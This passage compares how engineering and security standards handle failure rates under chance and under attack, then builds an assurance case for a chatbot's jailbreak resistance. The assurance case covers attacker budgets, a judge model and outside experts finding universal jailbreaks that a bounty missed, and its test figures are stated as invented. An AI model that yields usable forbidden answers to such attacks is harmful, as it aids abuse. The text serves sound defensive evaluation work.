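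Manufacturers usually calculate these rates from the failure rates of components instead of measuring them in tests, so a system can meet the one-in-a-billion requirement without a billion hours of software testing. The FAA treats the calculated rate as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the manufacturer may rely on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding mistakes in requirements and design. This process must be more rigorous when the possible harm is more serious.

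Aviation has a rule for latent failures that would be useful for detectors. A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens, such as a broken warning light. One accepted way to limit the danger is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure could go unnoticed to at most 1 in 1,000. If a detector silently stops receiving updates about once a year, the operator would need to check the updates roughly every nine hours to meet this limit.

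The calculations assume that failures happen by chance. In the FAA's example, a hidden failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and a second failure that would then be catastrophic occurs about once in a million hours. Multiplying the two gives about one in a billion per hour. An attacker who can disable a backup and then attack the main system makes both failures happen together, so the multiplication no longer applies.

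### Impostors and fake fingerprints

Biometric testing separates accidental errors from deliberate attacks. The ISO/IEC 19795 series of international standards covers how to measure accidental errors. A false match occurs when the system accepts a different person who has not tried to imitate the real user, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects the real user. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a silicone fingerprint, a photograph or a mask.

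For presentation attacks, testers calculate a separate error rate for each kind of fake. An average would obscure the weakness of a system that stops every photograph but accepts half of all silicone masks. The highest error rate among known kinds of fake is much closer to the worst case than an average would be, although it doesn't cover everything an attacker might make.

Certification schemes, rather than either standard, set the pass marks. One such scheme is that of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passwordless login. FIDO sets separate limits on how often a system may accept random matches and presentation attacks, and the limit for attacks is far higher.

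The main reason is that a fake copies the features the system looks for, while a random stranger's face or finger does not. The effort of testing also matters. If testers collect fingerprints from 250 people and compare everyone with everyone else, they get 31,125 pairs without collecting any more prints. If there were no false matches and the pairs were independent, this would support an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the false match rate, at 95% confidence. The pairs are not fully independent, because each person appears in 249 of them.

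There is no such shortcut for presentation attacks, because someone has to make each fake and hold it up to the sensor. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 attempts, all of which fail. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours for a single kind of fake. A more practical 300 failed attempts would support a limit of 1%.

A looser limit is reasonable if attacks are difficult to attempt. The attacker needs a copy of the right person's fingerprint and usually has to hold the phone, which may demand a passcode after a few failures. But the consequences for a targeted person can be serious. If a stranger's finger matches 1 time in 10,000 and a good fake works 10% of the time, then in five independent tries a stranger has a 0.05% chance of getting in, while someone with the fake has a 41% chance. A buyer who sees only the figure for strangers would badly underestimate the risk from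 a jealous partner or a skilled thief.

### Malware tests

Independent laboratories such as AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria compare antivirus products on recent malware. Their real-world tests include live malicious websites, so a product can block an attack at several stages, such as when the browser opens the page or when the malicious program starts. These tests are better evidence than a scan of stored files because they measure whether the computer ends up infected.

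Both laboratories also count false alarms on harmless software, and too many can lower a product's score or award. So a program that blocked everything would catch every attack but still do badly.

The results apply to the malware that the laboratories collected. A product that stops all 300 samples in a test has a miss rate of at most about 1% at 95% confidence, if the samples are independent and resemble what its users will meet. Criminals can also buy the product and change their malware until it gets through, and a test on ordinary samples collected beforehand does not measure how well the product resists this. AV-Comparatives runs a separate test with techniques from targeted attacks, but it uses too few scenarios to establish a low miss rate.

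### Rules for AI systems

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the instructions for use, providers must state the level of accuracy and how they measured it. The article also requires suitable protection against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It sets no maximum error rate, number of tests or attempt budget. The Act leaves the technical detail largely to harmonised standards, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

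Many security detectors may fall outside Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes biometric systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, states that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

Two other documents help developers decide what to test. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning names the attacks and describes known countermeasures and their limits. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has a baseline for securing AI systems that sets out security practices from design to retirement, including testing before release. Neither document specifies how often an adaptive attacker may succeed, so a developer could follow both and still have no figure to give customers.

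The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Error measured | Figure that passes | Tests behind the figure | Does anyone attack the system? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures | SIL 4: below 10⁻⁴ per demand or 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300,000 demands or 3 billion hours at 95% in Annex D, but as guidance only | Developers consider malicious actions in the hazard analysis |
| FAA guidance | Catastrophic failures | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Mostly calculation and development assurance | The figure assumes chance failures |
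| ISO/IEC 19795 | False matches and non-matches | Left to certification schemes such as FIDO's | Depends on the number of people | No, impostors make no effort |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Accepted fakes, by kind | Left to certification schemes such as FIDO's | Depends on the number of fakes and attempts | Yes, with fakes the testers prepare |
| Malware laboratories | Infections and false alarms | A score or award | Depends on the number of samples | Mostly with malware already in circulation |
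| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | "Appropriate" level | No number in the article | Providers must address attacks, with no set success rate |
| ETSI baseline | Security practices | No failure rate | No number | Testing required, with no set success rate |

Limits on the success rate of presentation attacks come closest to a numerical failure rate against attackers. But they apply only to the fakes used in the test, and someone may later discover a better material for making fakes.

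### Assurance cases

When no standard supplies a suitable figure, a developer can still present an assurance case, which links a claim to its evidence through explicit steps that a reader can challenge. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. The IEC draft suggests using one to demonstrate compliance, with "clear, comprehensive and defensible arguments, supported by evidence".

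Take a shortened version of the claim about a chatbot from the start: for the next six months, an attacker with 100 tries per request will get a usable answer to at most 1% of forbidden requests. An assurance case for it might look like this, with invented test results:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The judge recognises usable answers | It found all 300 that the testers had planted | Real ones may be harder to recognise |
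| 2. The testers' methods succeed on at most 1% of requests | They tried 300 requests up to 100 times each and got no usable answer | Many requests may be variants of a few |
| 3. An attacker gets no more than 100 tries | Rate limits and identity checks | Someone may open several accounts |
| 4. The system in use is the one the testers attacked | Records of the model version and threshold | An update may change its behaviour |
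| 5. **Weakest step:** attackers will do no better than the testers over the next six months | The testers' skills, tools and hours | Someone may find a new method |

The failure-free formula supports only the first two steps. The fifth step is the weakest because future attackers are not a random sample from the same population as the testers. Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage cascade would have failed at this step, because outside experts found universal jailbreaks that the bounty participants had missed.

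Littlewood and Strigini recommend treating doubts about assumptions and evidence as probabilities, like the uncertainty in the test result. Suppose an assessor has a 5% doubt about each of the first four steps and a 20% doubt about the fifth. The doubts add up to 40%, so confidence in the whole claim is at least 60%. The developer might reduce the doubt about the second step almost to zero by testing many more requests, but the guaranteed confidence would rise only to about 65%. Guaranteeing 95% confidence would require the five doubts to total no more than 5%.

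The developer would gain more by working on the fifth step. It could hire outside testers who have the newest attack tools, or shorten the period the claim covers from six months to one. It could also state in advance what would invalidate the case, such as the publication of a jailbreak that works on the system. Someone other than the developer should then look for flaws in the argument, to guard against the developer's optimism. The IEC draft likewise sets minimum levels of independence for the people who check a safety system.
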